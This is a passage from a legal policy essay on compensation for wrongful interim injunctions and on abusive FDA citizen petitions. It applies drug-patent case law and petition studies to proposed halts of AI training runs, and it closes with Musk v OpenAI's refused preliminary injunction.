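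Bayer replied that the companies seeking compensation had caused their own losses by deliberately launching products that infringed its patent. Under Hungary's civil code, an injured party cannot be compensated for damage it could reasonably have avoided, so on Bayer's view it owed them nothing.

In *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that national judges could refuse compensation on this ground. It reasoned that the directive protects targets against unjustified requests, and that a request is unjustified mainly when the patent owner faced no risk of irreparable harm. A competitor that launches despite a patent or a pending application appears to create such a risk. The court added that if lifting a measure were enough to prove the request unjustified, patent owners might be afraid to request one. National judges must still consider how both sides behaved and check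 that the requester did not abuse the procedure.

The ruling's weak point is that Richter and Exeltis were right about the patent, yet acting on that belief counted against them, while Bayer paid nothing for its mistake. Cotter asked on his blog, only half seriously, whether this was the court's worst decision ever. Taylor Wessing's *No automatic compensation for a wrongful PI, rules the CJEU* describes a better solution from the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules. He would have awarded damages and taken the risky launch into account when setting the amount.

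Applying the *Bayer* reasoning to AI would remove most of the deterrent. Any developer that continued a training run after a competitor accused it of crossing a red line would be in Richter's position, and could lose compensation even if the accusation was false.

### Mylan v. Gilead

The court considered the opposite kind of national law five years later. Gilead's patent on an HIV medicine it sold in Finland expired in July 2017, but the company also held a supplementary protection certificate, which extends a medicine's protection beyond the life of the patent. According to EPLAW, Mylan had won tenders from two public health districts that spring with a generic version. Gilead sued in September and obtained an injunction. Finland's Supreme Court lifted it in April 2019, and the Market Court declared the certificate invalid that September. Mylan then claimed €2,367,854.99 plus interest.

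Gilead argued that automatic liability was incompatible with *Bayer*. The Advocate General agreed that the Finnish system broke EU law, because he thought judges should examine all the circumstances before deciding whether the requester should pay (Borenius, 2024). If judges cannot do this, a patent owner who has behaved impeccably must still pay, and may decide that requesting an injunction is too risky.

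In January 2024 the judges rejected his advice. IPPT's *CJEU* (2024) reports their ruling that a country may make the requester liable without fault if its courts can adjust the amount to the circumstances, including the target's own part in the damage. Good behaviour by the patent owner can therefore reduce the compensation but not remove the liability. The judges permitted this system but did not require it, so Hungary could keep its own.

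Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU judgment of 11 January 2024 in Gilead v. Mylan* (2024) finds the two rulings hard to reconcile and asks whether patent owners will now take their cases elsewhere. Cotter is less worried, arguing in Comparative Patent Remedies that patent owners need injunctions in the countries where they are losing sales, so they will still seek them in Finland, but more carefully. He also sees nothing wrong with full compensation whenever a patent proves invalid.

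His answer to the deterrence argument is convincing for patents, since a compensation rule should make companies check their patents before stopping a competitor. It is less reassuring for AI, because a halt to a training run delays the model in every market at once, whereas an injunction in Finland leaves other European markets open. A requester would therefore need an order only from the tribunal with the mildest compensation rule.

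### The Australian government's claim against Sanofi

The largest of these claims came from a customer. Sanofi held the Australian patent on clopidogrel, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes, and the generic drug maker Apotex wanted to sell a copy. On 25 September 2007 Sanofi obtained an interim injunction and gave the usual undertaking. Apotex also agreed not to apply for a place on the national list of subsidised medicines. Sanofi won at trial in August 2008, but an appeal court revoked the patent in 2009. Apotex settled its own claim on the undertaking in 2014, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *The Federal Court's decision in Commonwealth v Sanofi*.

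The government, which pays for subsidised medicines, argued that a generic on the list would have lowered the price. In April 2013 it claimed about A$325 million from Sanofi. The High Court dismissed the claim by three votes to two on 11 December 2024, more than 17 years after the injunction, according to IPwars' *The undertaking as to damages*.

Most of the claim failed because the trial judge's final injunction replaced the interim one in August 2008, and the undertaking did not cover losses under the final injunction. That excluded about A$314 million of the alleged loss and left only about A$11 million. This gap could matter for AI too, because a developer that loses at trial and wins on appeal may have suffered most of its loss under a final injunction that the undertaking does not cover.

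Even for the A$11 million, the government had to prove that Apotex would probably have obtained a listing from 1 April 2008 without the interim injunction. Some evidence supported the government's case: Apotex's barrister had told the judge that it would apply, and the company had offered a A$50 million bank guarantee to cover Sanofi's possible losses. But Apotex had missed an earlier deadline, and when the judge granted the injunction he set the trial for 28 April 2008, so Apotex would have been launching four weeks before a trial that could make it liable for every sale.

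In July 2008 Apotex estimated that if it won at trial, launched and then lost on appeal, it could owe about A$166 million, more than five times its expected profit. The decision to launch was up to its founder, Barry Sherman, who had changed his mind about Australia before. The government did not call him as a witness, and Apotex had blacked out much of his correspondence as legally privileged. The judges refused to guess whether he would have launched.

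The early trial, which would normally help a target, thus weakened the claim for compensation, because it gave Apotex a reason to wait voluntarily.

The correspondence also shows that a target may come to like a halt. In August 2008 an Apotex executive wondered whether the best outcome would be to win at trial and leave the injunction in place during Sanofi's appeal. Apotex would avoid "potentially ruinous damages" and could collect compensation from Sanofi for the extra time if the appeal failed. An AI developer with a disappointing model might make a similar calculation, since full compensation gives it little reason to contest the halt or limit its loss in other ways.

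### The Unified Patent Court's first cases

The Unified Patent Court "may" order compensation under its rules when it revokes an interim measure. The first major claim arose from an injunction that 10x Genomics won against NanoString, a direct competitor, in September 2023. The court's Munich division barred NanoString from selling its CosMx laboratory instruments in 17 countries. NanoString complained that 10x was misusing rulings that were not yet final "to eliminate competition", Life Sciences IP Review reports. The defendants had asked for security of at least €20 million, but the court ordered none, according to *First hearing for PI damages per RoP 213.2 at the UPC* (2025), by their lawyers at Bird & Bird.

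NanoString filed for bankruptcy in February 2024. Later that month, the appeal judges overturned the injunction because they thought the patent was probably invalid (Klos, 2024). An American jury had also ordered NanoString to pay 10x about $31 million in a separate case, according to Fierce Biotech, so the bankruptcy does not prove that the injunction ruined the company or that 10x intended it to.

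A year later the business, by then called Bruker Spatial Biology, claimed €28.1 million as an interim payment and asked to see 10x's books. Osborne Clarke's *Bruker Spatial Biology (formerly Nanostring) & Ors v 10x Genomics & Anor* reports that the business paid a court fee of €253,000 to make the claim. The companies settled in May 2025, before any judge had valued the loss and more than a year after NanoString went bankrupt. The court returned 60 percent of the fee, and in October the appeal judges refused to return the rest.

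Comparative Patent Remedies (2025) reports that two of NanoString's lawyers have since argued that a court that regularly grants injunctions should just as regularly hold requesters liable when it lifts them. The lawyers have an obvious interest, but their point is sound, because a requester can hope to escape paying compensation if it is left to the judges' discretion.

In a dispute between Kodak and Fujifilm, the Unified Patent Court (2026) held on 3 August that a revoked injunction generally counts as never having had legal effect, so the target owes no penalties for having disobeyed it. That injunction was permanent, but the reasoning seems to apply equally well to interim halts. The International Court of Justice took the opposite view in Ukraine's case about the Crimean Tatars.

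Under the patent court's rule, a target that is confident of winning can carry on and risk the penalties. This makes a weak request less valuable to a rival. But applying the rule to AI red lines would be dangerous, because a developer can be sure its model is safe and still be wrong.

EIP's *OTEC Präzisionsfinish GmbH vs STEROS GPA INNOVATIVE S.L* (2026) describes a case in which the requester obtained a surprise inspection but did not sue in time. In May 2026 the court's Düsseldorf division revoked the inspection order and told the requester to return the evidence and delete its copies. According to Mondaq, the target could get compensation only for losses that it specified, and its lawyers' fees did not count. A developer whose competitor had seen its training methods would struggle to specify any loss.

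### When delay is worth the price

Suppose a medicine earns its maker $100 million a year without competition. With a generic on the market, the original maker would earn $40 million a year and the generic company $20 million. A wrongful one-year halt gains the original maker $60 million and costs the generic company $20 million. The original maker can compensate the generic company in full and still keep $40 million of that gain.

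Patients, insurers and governments supply that money by paying the higher price for another year. In this example, competition would lower the two companies' combined profit by $40 million and save buyers at least that much. If buyers could also claim compensation, as the Australian undertaking allows, the requester would owe at least $60 million in total and keep none of its gain. In practice, most buyers lose too little to sue, and the Australian government, a very large buyer, lost its case.

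The prospect of such open-ended liability seems to have made even rich drug companies hesitate to seek interim injunctions, although nobody had yet enforced it. Mondaq reports that Australian applications for these injunctions in such patent disputes halved in the seven years from 2018, compared with the previous seven, and attributes the fall to the government's claim against Sanofi. Other things may have changed too, and the figure does not show whether the applications that were not made would have been weak.

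When an interim injunction proves wrong, compensation can be the only remedy left for the company it stopped. In April 2026 the Unified Patent Court's appeal judges held that the short time left on a medicine's protection was no reason to refuse an interim ban, according to IPPT's *Merz v Viatris* (2026). A generic company kept off the market for those last months cannot get its early start back.

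A company in an AI race might gain much more than a year's sales if a halt let it overtake the leader. A government might not measure the benefit in money. If it believed a foreign laboratory was about to give another state a military advantage, it could consider several billion dollars a reasonable price for a six-month halt.

### What a lost lead is worth

Mylan could state its loss to the cent, presumably because it had already won its tenders. The Australian government knew the product and the pricing rules, but its claim failed because the loss depended on a decision Apotex never had to make.

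Proving that a regulator would have granted permission can be just as hard. In 1981 the High Court of Australia considered the case of Air Express, which an injunction had prevented from getting permission to import aircraft. The company received no compensation because it could not show that it would otherwise have obtained permission and imported them. A national licensing system for AI models would put halted developers in the same position.

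A developer halted during a training run might have to prove that the run would have succeeded, that the model would have passed its safety tests, that the company would have released it, and that customers would have come before a competitor caught up. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be 41 percent. A court that asks whether the developer would probably have made the profit would award nothing. If the profit was $1 billion, the developer would have lost a chance worth $410 million.

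Courts could instead award the value of the lost chance. The High Court of Australia left some room for this by repeating that the method of assessing compensation "cannot be constrained by a rigid formulation". But someone would still have to estimate the probabilities, and the developer would have an incentive to give high estimates.

Losses are harder to prove in a fast-moving field. A medicine can sell in the same form for decades, so its sales after a ban give a fair idea of what it would have sold during the ban. A halted AI model may return to a market where better models have replaced it. Its poor sales could be the result of the halt, or it might have failed anyway. If a target had only a one-in-ten chance of proving its loss, the weak request in the earlier payoff model would be worth $96 million to the rival, compared with $15 million if payment were certain.

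A tribunal could avoid much of this by setting a daily rate when it orders the halt, based on audited costs such as idle staff and computers, so the target would not have to prove what it would have earned. But the rate would leave out most of the value of being ahead, and a rich rival would know exactly what each day of delay costs.

### Requesters who cannot pay

Suppose a research charity with $5 million finds good evidence that a training run is dangerous, but sees a 20 percent chance that it is mistaken. If a halt would cost the developer $200 million, the charity's expected liability is $40 million, eight times its assets. If the tribunal demands full security in advance, the charity cannot request a halt. If the tribunal accepts a promise to pay instead, the charity can request one, but a mistake would bankrupt it and the developer would recover at most $5 million.

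The usual rules on security make this worse. Mondaq reports that in March 2025, in Sumi Agro's dispute with Syngenta, the Unified Patent Court's appeal judges said a target can rely on the requester's finances to show that compensation would be unduly hard to collect. That is sensible between companies, but it means the poorest requesters are the most likely to have to provide security.

Judges have sometimes made exceptions. American courts have set nominal bonds for environmental groups. In *Allen v. Jambo Holdings* (1980), the English Court of Appeal let a widow on legal aid keep an order that stopped an aircraft from leaving the country, although her undertaking was worth very little. Such a waiver leaves the whole loss with a target that may have done nothing wrong. A cap divides the loss, though not equally. If the limit were $500,000, the charity would risk a tenth of its money and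 the developer would bear any loss above the limit.

A rival could exploit either concession by funding a charity to make the request in its place. The tribunal would have to ask who was funding the request, and remove the limit if the money came from a competitor. It should also set the limit before the halt begins. *Mylan* permits an adjustment afterwards, so an honest requester has to risk financial ruin before it learns whether the judge will reduce the compensation it owes.

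## Safety petitions by drug makers against generic rivals

A drug company can also try to delay a competitor without going to court, by telling a safety regulator that the competitor's product may be unsafe. Unlike a company that obtains an injunction, it doesn't post a bond or promise compensation. An AI company could make the same kind of complaint about a competitor's model.

### The citizen petition

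In the United States, the complaint is usually a citizen petition. Anyone may file one to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to change a rule or to take or refrain from some other action. The procedure dates from the 1970s, when reformers hoped public participation would stop regulators from serving the industries they were supposed to police.

A petition does not stop an approval by itself, but the FDA has to answer it, which can take specialists from several disciplines, and the agency is reluctant to approve a drug while a safety question about it is open. A typical petition from a brand-name company argues that a generic needs more tests to prove it is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the same place in the body at the same rate. This is a real scientific question that the FDA cannot dismiss without studying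 it.

Even a short delay is valuable. A brand-name drug loses 45 to 90 percent of the market in the first year of generic competition, according to Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions*. Earlier research cited in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, by Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), found that one petition delayed generic versions of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL for 133 days and cost consumers $600 million, or about $4.5 million a day.

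### What the petition studies found

Carrier and Minniti examined all 124 petitions from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act against a pending generic application. Brand-name companies filed 92 percent of them. By the researchers' count, the FDA had decided 109 petitions by the time of the study, denying 100 and granting 9.

This count involves some judgment. The FDA granted part of a petition and denied the rest in 23 decisions, and Carrier and Minniti classed 17 of these as denials because the granted part made no practical difference. For example, the FDA agreed to disclose its test methods for copies of the eye drug Restasis but refused to require the extra tests that the petitioners wanted. The FDA denied petitions outright in 83 of the 109 decisions, or 76 percent.

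The petitions in the study protected 129 brand-name products. In 50 cases, a company petitioned within six months of the date a patent or a period of FDA exclusivity expired, and the FDA denied 49 of those 50. The average petition grew from 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015, and the FDA granted only one of the 31 longer-than-average petitions it decided.

The FDA approved six generics on the day it denied a petition about them, and another 17 within a month, although 10 of those 17 were copies of a single drug, Seroquel. The FDA may have held back the approvals until it had answered the petitions. But it may also have delayed its answers until the generics were ready for approval, because an earlier denial would have given the brand-name company time to challenge it in court. Carrier and Minniti accept that the cause is hard to establish.

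Feldman and colleagues started with 1,790 petitions on all subjects from 2000 to 2012. They removed those that could not delay a generic and those from advocacy groups, then matched the rest to generic applications that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2015. Almost 15 percent of all petitions could have delayed a generic, and in some years the share reached 20 percent. Petitions from competitors had roughly doubled since 2003. Companies most often filed them in the last six months before the FDA approved the generic, which looks like a final attempt to hold off competition.

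The timing result covers only generics that the FDA eventually approved, because the others have no approval date to measure from. A petition that permanently kept a bad generic off the market would not appear in these figures.

One petition in the study is hard to explain as a sincere safety concern. Mutual sold the first generic version of felodipine, a blood pressure drug, and Mylan applied in early 2007 to sell another. Later that year, Mutual petitioned the FDA about a possible interaction between felodipine and Seville orange juice. The FDA searched its database of side effects and found no report of the juice interacting with any drug. In April 2008, the FDA rejected almost everything Mutual had asked for and approved Mylan's version on the same day.

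### Why denials do not prove abuse

A company that petitions only to cause delay expects to lose, so widespread abuse would produce a high denial rate, but honest petitions could too. If keeping a generic off the market for a year is worth $100 million to a company, even an 8 percent chance of success is worth $8 million, so a company with a sincere objection will file even when it will probably lose. Many petitions also ask the FDA to overrule its own testing standards, which it is unlikely to do regardless of the petitioner's motive.

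The FDA's overall denial rate is not enough to calculate what share of petitions companies file only for delay, because nobody knows how often the agency denies honest ones. Suppose it denies 99 percent of the petitions filed only for delay. If it also denies 80 percent of honest petitions, an overall denial rate of 92 percent means that about 63 percent of petitions were filed only for delay. If it denies 90 percent of honest ones, that share is only about 22 percent.

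Late filing is better evidence, but it also has an innocent explanation, since a company has most reason to examine a generic when one is about to reach the market. Together, the petitions' late dates, growing length and near-certain failure make it likely that many companies wanted the delay, but they don't show which ones did.

Some competitors' petitions are also right. In 2011 two drug companies, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark, asked the FDA not to approve certain oxycodone painkillers unless they met limits on impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA had been trying to reduce these impurities since 2002, and it agreed to require either the limits or studies showing that the impurities were unlikely to cause cancer or mutations. Feldman and colleagues discuss a ban on petitions by competitors if most of them are improper, but a ban would have excluded this one.

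### ViroPharma and Vancocin

The best-known accusation of abuse concerns ViroPharma, which sold Vancocin capsules for a life-threatening gut infection. No patent or regulatory exclusivity protected the capsules. The FDA's demand for clinical studies in patients to prove that a copy worked kept generics away, according to midpage's case summary. The FDA then indicated that a lab test of how the capsules dissolve could be enough, and generic companies began applying in 2007.

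ViroPharma contested the new standard from 2006 to 2012. Carrier (2018), in *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, counts 24 citizen petitions and 22 other filings. The law firm Jones Day (2019) describes 43 filings with the FDA and three federal lawsuits, for the same total of 46. Many of the filings counted as petitions were amendments to a single petition.

In April 2012 the FDA rejected ViroPharma's petition as unsupported and approved three generic versions of Vancocin. Vancocin lost 70 percent of its sales within a few months, according to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleged that ViroPharma's filings were shams that had delayed the generics. Five years passed between the first generic applications and the approvals, but no court decided how much of that time was due to ViroPharma.

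The company had at least an arguable case at first, because the FDA was abandoning a stricter test that it had long required for drugs of this type. But the fortieth filing seems unlikely to have contained any useful information that wasn't in the first few.

The FTC did not sue until February 2017, almost five years after the filings had stopped. By then ViroPharma belonged to Shire, which had sold Vancocin in 2014. The FTC sued under section 13(b) of its governing statute, which lets it go to federal court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It argued that a past violation was enough if the company was reasonably likely to do something similar. The trial court dismissed the suit, and in February 2019 a federal appeals court agreed, because the FTC had admitted that Shire was not breaking the law and had not alleged that it was about to. Locke Lord (2019) quotes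 the court as relying on the "clear text" of the section.

The suit therefore failed because the FTC chose the wrong procedure for old conduct. The appeals court never considered whether the petitions were abusive, and the trial court had rejected Shire's argument that the right to petition protected them, as Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings* points out. The FTC could still have brought a case before its own administrative court, but according to Jones Day, that route normally leads only to an order to stop, with no payment unless the company disobeys. Such an order would have achieved very little because Shire no longer owned the drug.

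A penalty that may come a decade after the first filing does little to deter a rival from raising a false alarm, especially if it lets the rival keep all the profit. An AI company might gain and use its lead within a few months.

### The filters in section 505(q)

Congress had tried to deal with such petitions in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the federal drug law. Its most important rule is that the FDA must not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless it reviews the petition and decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA must also consider the petition separately from the generic application. If it decides on a delay, it has 30 days to tell the generic company why and, where useful, what further data to send.

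The FDA has counted few delays caused by petitions. Six petitions delayed eight generic products by 9 to 138 days between fiscal years 2008 and 2015, according to FDA figures cited by Carrier and Minniti. FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* adds a delay of 28 days in 2016 and none in 2017. But Carrier and Minniti consider the FDA's definition of delay narrow. The official count may miss weeks lost when staff finish answering a petition before they complete an approval. Ned Sharpless, then the FDA's acting head, said in 2019 that petitions had rarely delayed specific approvals but that "these shenanigans" could burden the review process, according to Center for Biosimilars.

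Such a default would greatly reduce what a rival gains from a weak complaint about an AI model. The default is safe for medicines because the FDA already has the generic company's data and will not approve the drug until it finishes its own review. But an AI regulator that had never examined the model would let work continue without knowing whether the complaint was right.

The law also requires the petitioner to certify that the petition is not frivolous, that it includes unfavourable as well as favourable information, and that the petitioner did not deliberately delay filing. The signed certification must give the date the petitioner learned of the problem and name anyone paying for the petition. The last requirement would help expose rivals who pay a charity to complain for them.

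The certification only works if someone checks it. Mutual certified that it first learned of the orange juice evidence on 5 November 2007, but the study it relied on was published in 2001, before the FDA approved Mutual's own drug. The FDA noted the discrepancy in a footnote to its reply.

Congress also gave the FDA 180 days to answer a petition, which a 2012 law shortened to 150, and the agency cannot extend the deadline even if the petitioner agrees. A company can avoid this limit by filing again. In 2012 Purdue petitioned against a generic version of its painkiller OxyContin, filed a second petition on the same subject six weeks later and then withdrew the first. The FDA denied the second 191 days after the first was filed. Teva filed eight petitions between 2008 and 2015 against generic versions of its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, two of them more than 130 pages long. The FDA denied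 all eight. It denied the last after 15 days and approved a generic the same day.

Because of the deadline, FDA staff must handle these petitions before others that may raise important public health concerns, according to the agency's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, which covers the year to September 2023. The FDA has met most deadlines partly by moving people from other work. If an AI regulator had to answer complaints about unreleased models first, a competitor's complaint could delay its response to a researcher's warning about a model that millions of people already use. Authorities that take complaints from outsiders, as national regulators do under the EU AI Act, would need to rank them by danger instead.

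### Summary denial

The last filter is summary denial, which lets the FDA reject an abusive petition without working through its science. Under the clause, which RAPS quotes, the FDA can do this only if the petitioner's primary purpose is to delay an approval and the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issues on its face.

As of 2016, the FDA had never used this power, according to Carrier and Minniti. It apparently first cited the clause as a ground for denial in December 2021, when it rejected a petition from Par, which sold the blood pressure drug Vasostrict. Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition* gives the details. On 8 November, Par asked the FDA not to approve a generic from Eagle unless Eagle could show that its product's acidity would stay within limits throughout its shelf life. Par said the pH would drift upward, but a federal court had rejected this argument that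 summer in Par's patent suit against Eagle. The FDA complained that the petition did not address the court's findings.

The FDA replied after 37 days that it "would have grounds" to deny the petition because Par appeared to have filed it mainly for delay. It approved Eagle's generic the same day and referred Par to the FTC. Par denied that it had filed the petition for delay. It said it had cited the court's decision in its petition, and that the court had never seen data on batches at the upper end of Eagle's permitted range.

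Even here the FDA answered Par's scientific claims, which is the work that summary denial is meant to avoid. FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists Par's as the only petition that year with delay as its primary purpose, and the next year's report lists none. The FDA thus appears to have used summary denial once among the 265 petitions it resolved between 2008 and 2023.

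The two conditions probably explain why. A company with competent scientists can nearly always raise an issue that looks valid on its face, and by the time the FDA is sure the issue has no merit, the agency has done most of the work of an ordinary denial. Accusing the company over its motive would only give it something else to dispute in court.

Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes a Senate proposal to list the signs that a petition is meant to delay approval, including repeated petitions, filing close to the approval date, and waiting to file after learning of the problem. Such a list would make it easier to defend a finding that a petition was meant to delay. But an honest company that discovered a defect a month before approval would also file close to the approval date, so the FDA should not treat the date alone as proof.

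### Whether petitions fell

Petitions initially increased after the 2007 law. In an earlier study, Carrier found that the average number rose from 27 a year to 34, and that petitions by brand-name companies against generics rose from 9 to 16. Feldman and colleagues also concluded that the law had not stopped the practice.

The FDA's yearly figures show a clear fall about a decade later, around the time it issued guidance on how it would recognise petitions meant to delay generic drugs. It published the draft in October 2018 and the final version in September 2019. The FDA said it would name such petitions in its reports to Congress and refer them to the FTC.

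| | Fiscal years 2008–2018 | Fiscal years 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions resolved per year | 21 | 7 |
| Denied | 160 (69%) | 29 (85%) |
| Granted in part | 54 | 4 |
| Granted in full | 10 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | 1 |

In fiscal year 2023 the FDA received only four petitions of this kind, while it approved 782 generics. The agency thinks the guidance may have contributed to the decline. The FTC's suit against Shire may also have made companies more careful, even though it failed. Companies may also have moved to other tactics. Feldman and colleagues believe that petitions themselves became popular because courts were restricting payments to generic companies for staying off the market.

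The share of petitions that the FDA denied rose after the guidance, whereas it should have fallen if the guidance had discouraged mainly weak petitions. Denials fell from about 15 a year to 6, but petitions that succeeded at least in part fell proportionally more, from about 6 a year to fewer than one. In American patent cases after *eBay*, by contrast, the requests that disappeared were mostly ones that judges would have refused. The later petition numbers are small, and the FDA may simply have become stricter, but the threat of public accusation and an FTC referral may also have deterred some companies with valid concerns.

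### The sham-litigation test

A company harmed by a competitor's false alarm can also sue under American antitrust law, which forbids some ways of excluding competitors. But the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, so courts generally do not punish a company for asking an agency or a judge to act against its rival, unless the request is a sham.

The Supreme Court defined a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Film studios had sued a hotel operator for copyright infringement for renting videodiscs to its guests, and lost. The operator said the studios had sued only to suppress competition. The court held that a plaintiff's motive can be considered only if the lawsuit is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. A baseless lawsuit is a sham if the plaintiff was trying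 to hurt a competitor through the process itself, such as its cost and delay, rather than through the result. The studios had reasonable grounds for their claim, so their motive did not matter.

The order of the steps protects people who complain in good faith. Almost every company that petitions against a rival hopes to benefit, and its internal emails will probably show it. If courts examined motive first, the target of a safety warning could respond with an antitrust suit and search those emails for years, even if the warning was true. Many companies would then keep quiet about real dangers.

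The test fails to catch claims that are poor but arguable. In the earlier payoff example, a rival with a weak claim expects one in five of its halts to prove justified. A court would hardly call such a claim baseless, so the penalty would never apply and the rival would still expect to gain $105 million. The test also works poorly against repeated filings, since each of 46 filings might be barely arguable. For a long series, some American appeals courts therefore ask instead whether the company was filing without regard to merit.

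Approval of a generic on the same day the FDA denies a petition has not helped generic companies prove that the petition was a sham either. Carrier and Minniti describe a 2016 case in which Apotex sued Acorda over its citizen petition and pointed to this timing. The appeals court thought the FDA's own guidance on these petitions weakened any inference of a sham. Carrier and Minniti reply that the timing can still be evidence of delay, even if it cannot prove a sham.

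The test would be even weaker for AI, because researchers disagree about which abilities make a model dangerous and how to measure them, whereas chemists largely agree on how to tell whether two capsules dissolve in the same way. Very few warnings about a model would therefore be so poor that no reasonable expert could believe them.

Penalizing false certifications may work better than penalizing baseless claims. A tribunal can compare the date a company says it learned of a danger with the date of the study it relies on, or check whether the company left out a test result it had in its files. Neither check requires the tribunal to settle the science or determine what the company believed. A company that discloses what it knows could then raise even a doubtful alarm without fear of punishment, though the tribunal would still have to decide quickly whether the alarm justified a halt.

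## Court fights between AI companies

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a competitor seeking an interim halt against an AI company. Musk said he was protecting a charity, and OpenAI said he was trying to slow a competitor. The suit was about charity and competition law, not dangerous models, but a court considering a rival's request to halt an AI program would face a similar mix of public and private interests.

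Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman and others, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from Microsoft through a for-profit subsidiary. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* recounts that Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case and filed a larger one in federal court in August. In November he added two plaintiffs: Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and xAI, his own AI company, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT.

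### The four requests

The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction with four parts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four on 4 March 2025. She explained her reasons in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

| What the injunction would have stopped until judgment | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|
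| Agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors | Weak evidence of any such agreement or of irreparable harm |
| Overlapping board members at OpenAI and Microsoft, and use of sensitive information gained that way | Both people concerned had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs made this claim |
| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, or the transfer of its important assets | Uncertainty about whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust |
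| Business between OpenAI and companies in which a defendant had a financial interest | Neither Musk nor Zilis had the right to bring this claim |

None of this would have directly stopped OpenAI from training models. But OpenAI's lawyers later argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). An order blocking the restructuring could therefore have slowed OpenAI by making it harder to raise money.

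xAI's own grievance was the first request. It said that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to put money into competitors. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could not bring this claim himself, because he and xAI are legally separate, so xAI had to prove it alone. It relied mainly on three newspaper articles and could not produce a sworn statement from a single investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had only told some investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made active investments in a competitor.

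xAI also argued that the AI market is special, because whoever moves first gains an advantage that others cannot easily recover from. Any AI company seeking a halt against the leader would probably say the same. xAI's only evidence for it was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a two-year lead. The judge found this insufficient, especially since xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

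### The charity claim

Musk had a better case on the conversion. He had no contract, but he had emails from OpenAI's early years in which the founders discussed its charitable purpose. In September 2017 he told them to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or do something on their own, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI produced evidence suggesting that Musk had once considered turning it into a for-profit company himself. Gonzalez Rogers called the outcome a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

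The judge accepted that the other conditions for interim relief would favour Musk if a charitable trust existed. To show irreparable harm, his lawyers first complained at the hearing that OpenAI had raised tax-subsidized money to develop its technology while its competitors had to manage without. The judge asked whether they really meant that people should not get a tax deduction for supporting a nonprofit that then uses the money for profit. They agreed, and she accepted that using tax-deductible donations this way would do significant and irreparable harm to the public.

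A week after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI argued that he could hardly object to a transfer of those assets while trying to buy them. The judge said she did not need to consider the offer but that it undermined the claim of irreparable harm. The offer weakens Musk's credibility as a guardian of the charity, but the public's interest in how a charity uses its assets does not depend on who complains. Piedmont Exedra notes that the judge kept the question of his motives separate from that interest.

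### An early trial instead of a halt

Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold a trial on the conversion in the fall of 2025 if the parties put the less urgent claims on hold. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. xAI's complaint about investors would have to wait, because she was offering the early trial for the public's benefit, not the companies'. This is a useful way to handle a request with mixed motives, because it gives a quick answer on the part that might protect the public without also speeding up the part that would mainly help a competitor.

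An early trial reduces the harm from a wrongly refused halt. Suppose an unlawful conversion would do $10 million of irreparable harm a month, and the claim has an even chance of success. If the trial is 22 months away, the expected harm from refusing a halt is 0.5 × 22 × $10 million, or $110 million. A trial after 7 months reduces this to $35 million without stopping the target's work. An early trial also reduces the harm from a wrongly granted halt, so the judge's decision on the halt matters less.

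This calculation assumes that the harm builds up steadily, but OpenAI's conversion was a single event. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late 2025, and the trial did not begin until late April 2026, almost 14 months after the refusal. Musk then had to ask the court to reverse the conversion and return about $150 billion to the nonprofit. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said such an order would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI and would have sent shockwaves through the world economy, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*. Judges would hesitate to issue such an order, just as Denmark expected judges to hesitate to make it alter a finished bridge.

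An early trial can therefore replace a halt only if it ends before the developer takes the step that is hard to undo. A tribunal could make the developer promise not to take that step before judgment, much as Denmark did over its bridge. If the tribunal missed its deadline, the developer would need a way to be released from the promise, or it would become an open-ended halt.

The offer also gave Musk some of what a halt might have given him, which shows that a requester can lose the motion and still put pressure on its rival. He could expect to obtain internal documents and question OpenAI's leaders under oath, and Piedmont Exedra suggests that investors would become wary of a company whose structure was going to trial. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, considered the decision a win for Musk. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the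 Effective Altruism Forum, responds to several commentators interested in AI safety who also thought the order was much worse for OpenAI than the headlines suggested.

### Was the suit about competition?

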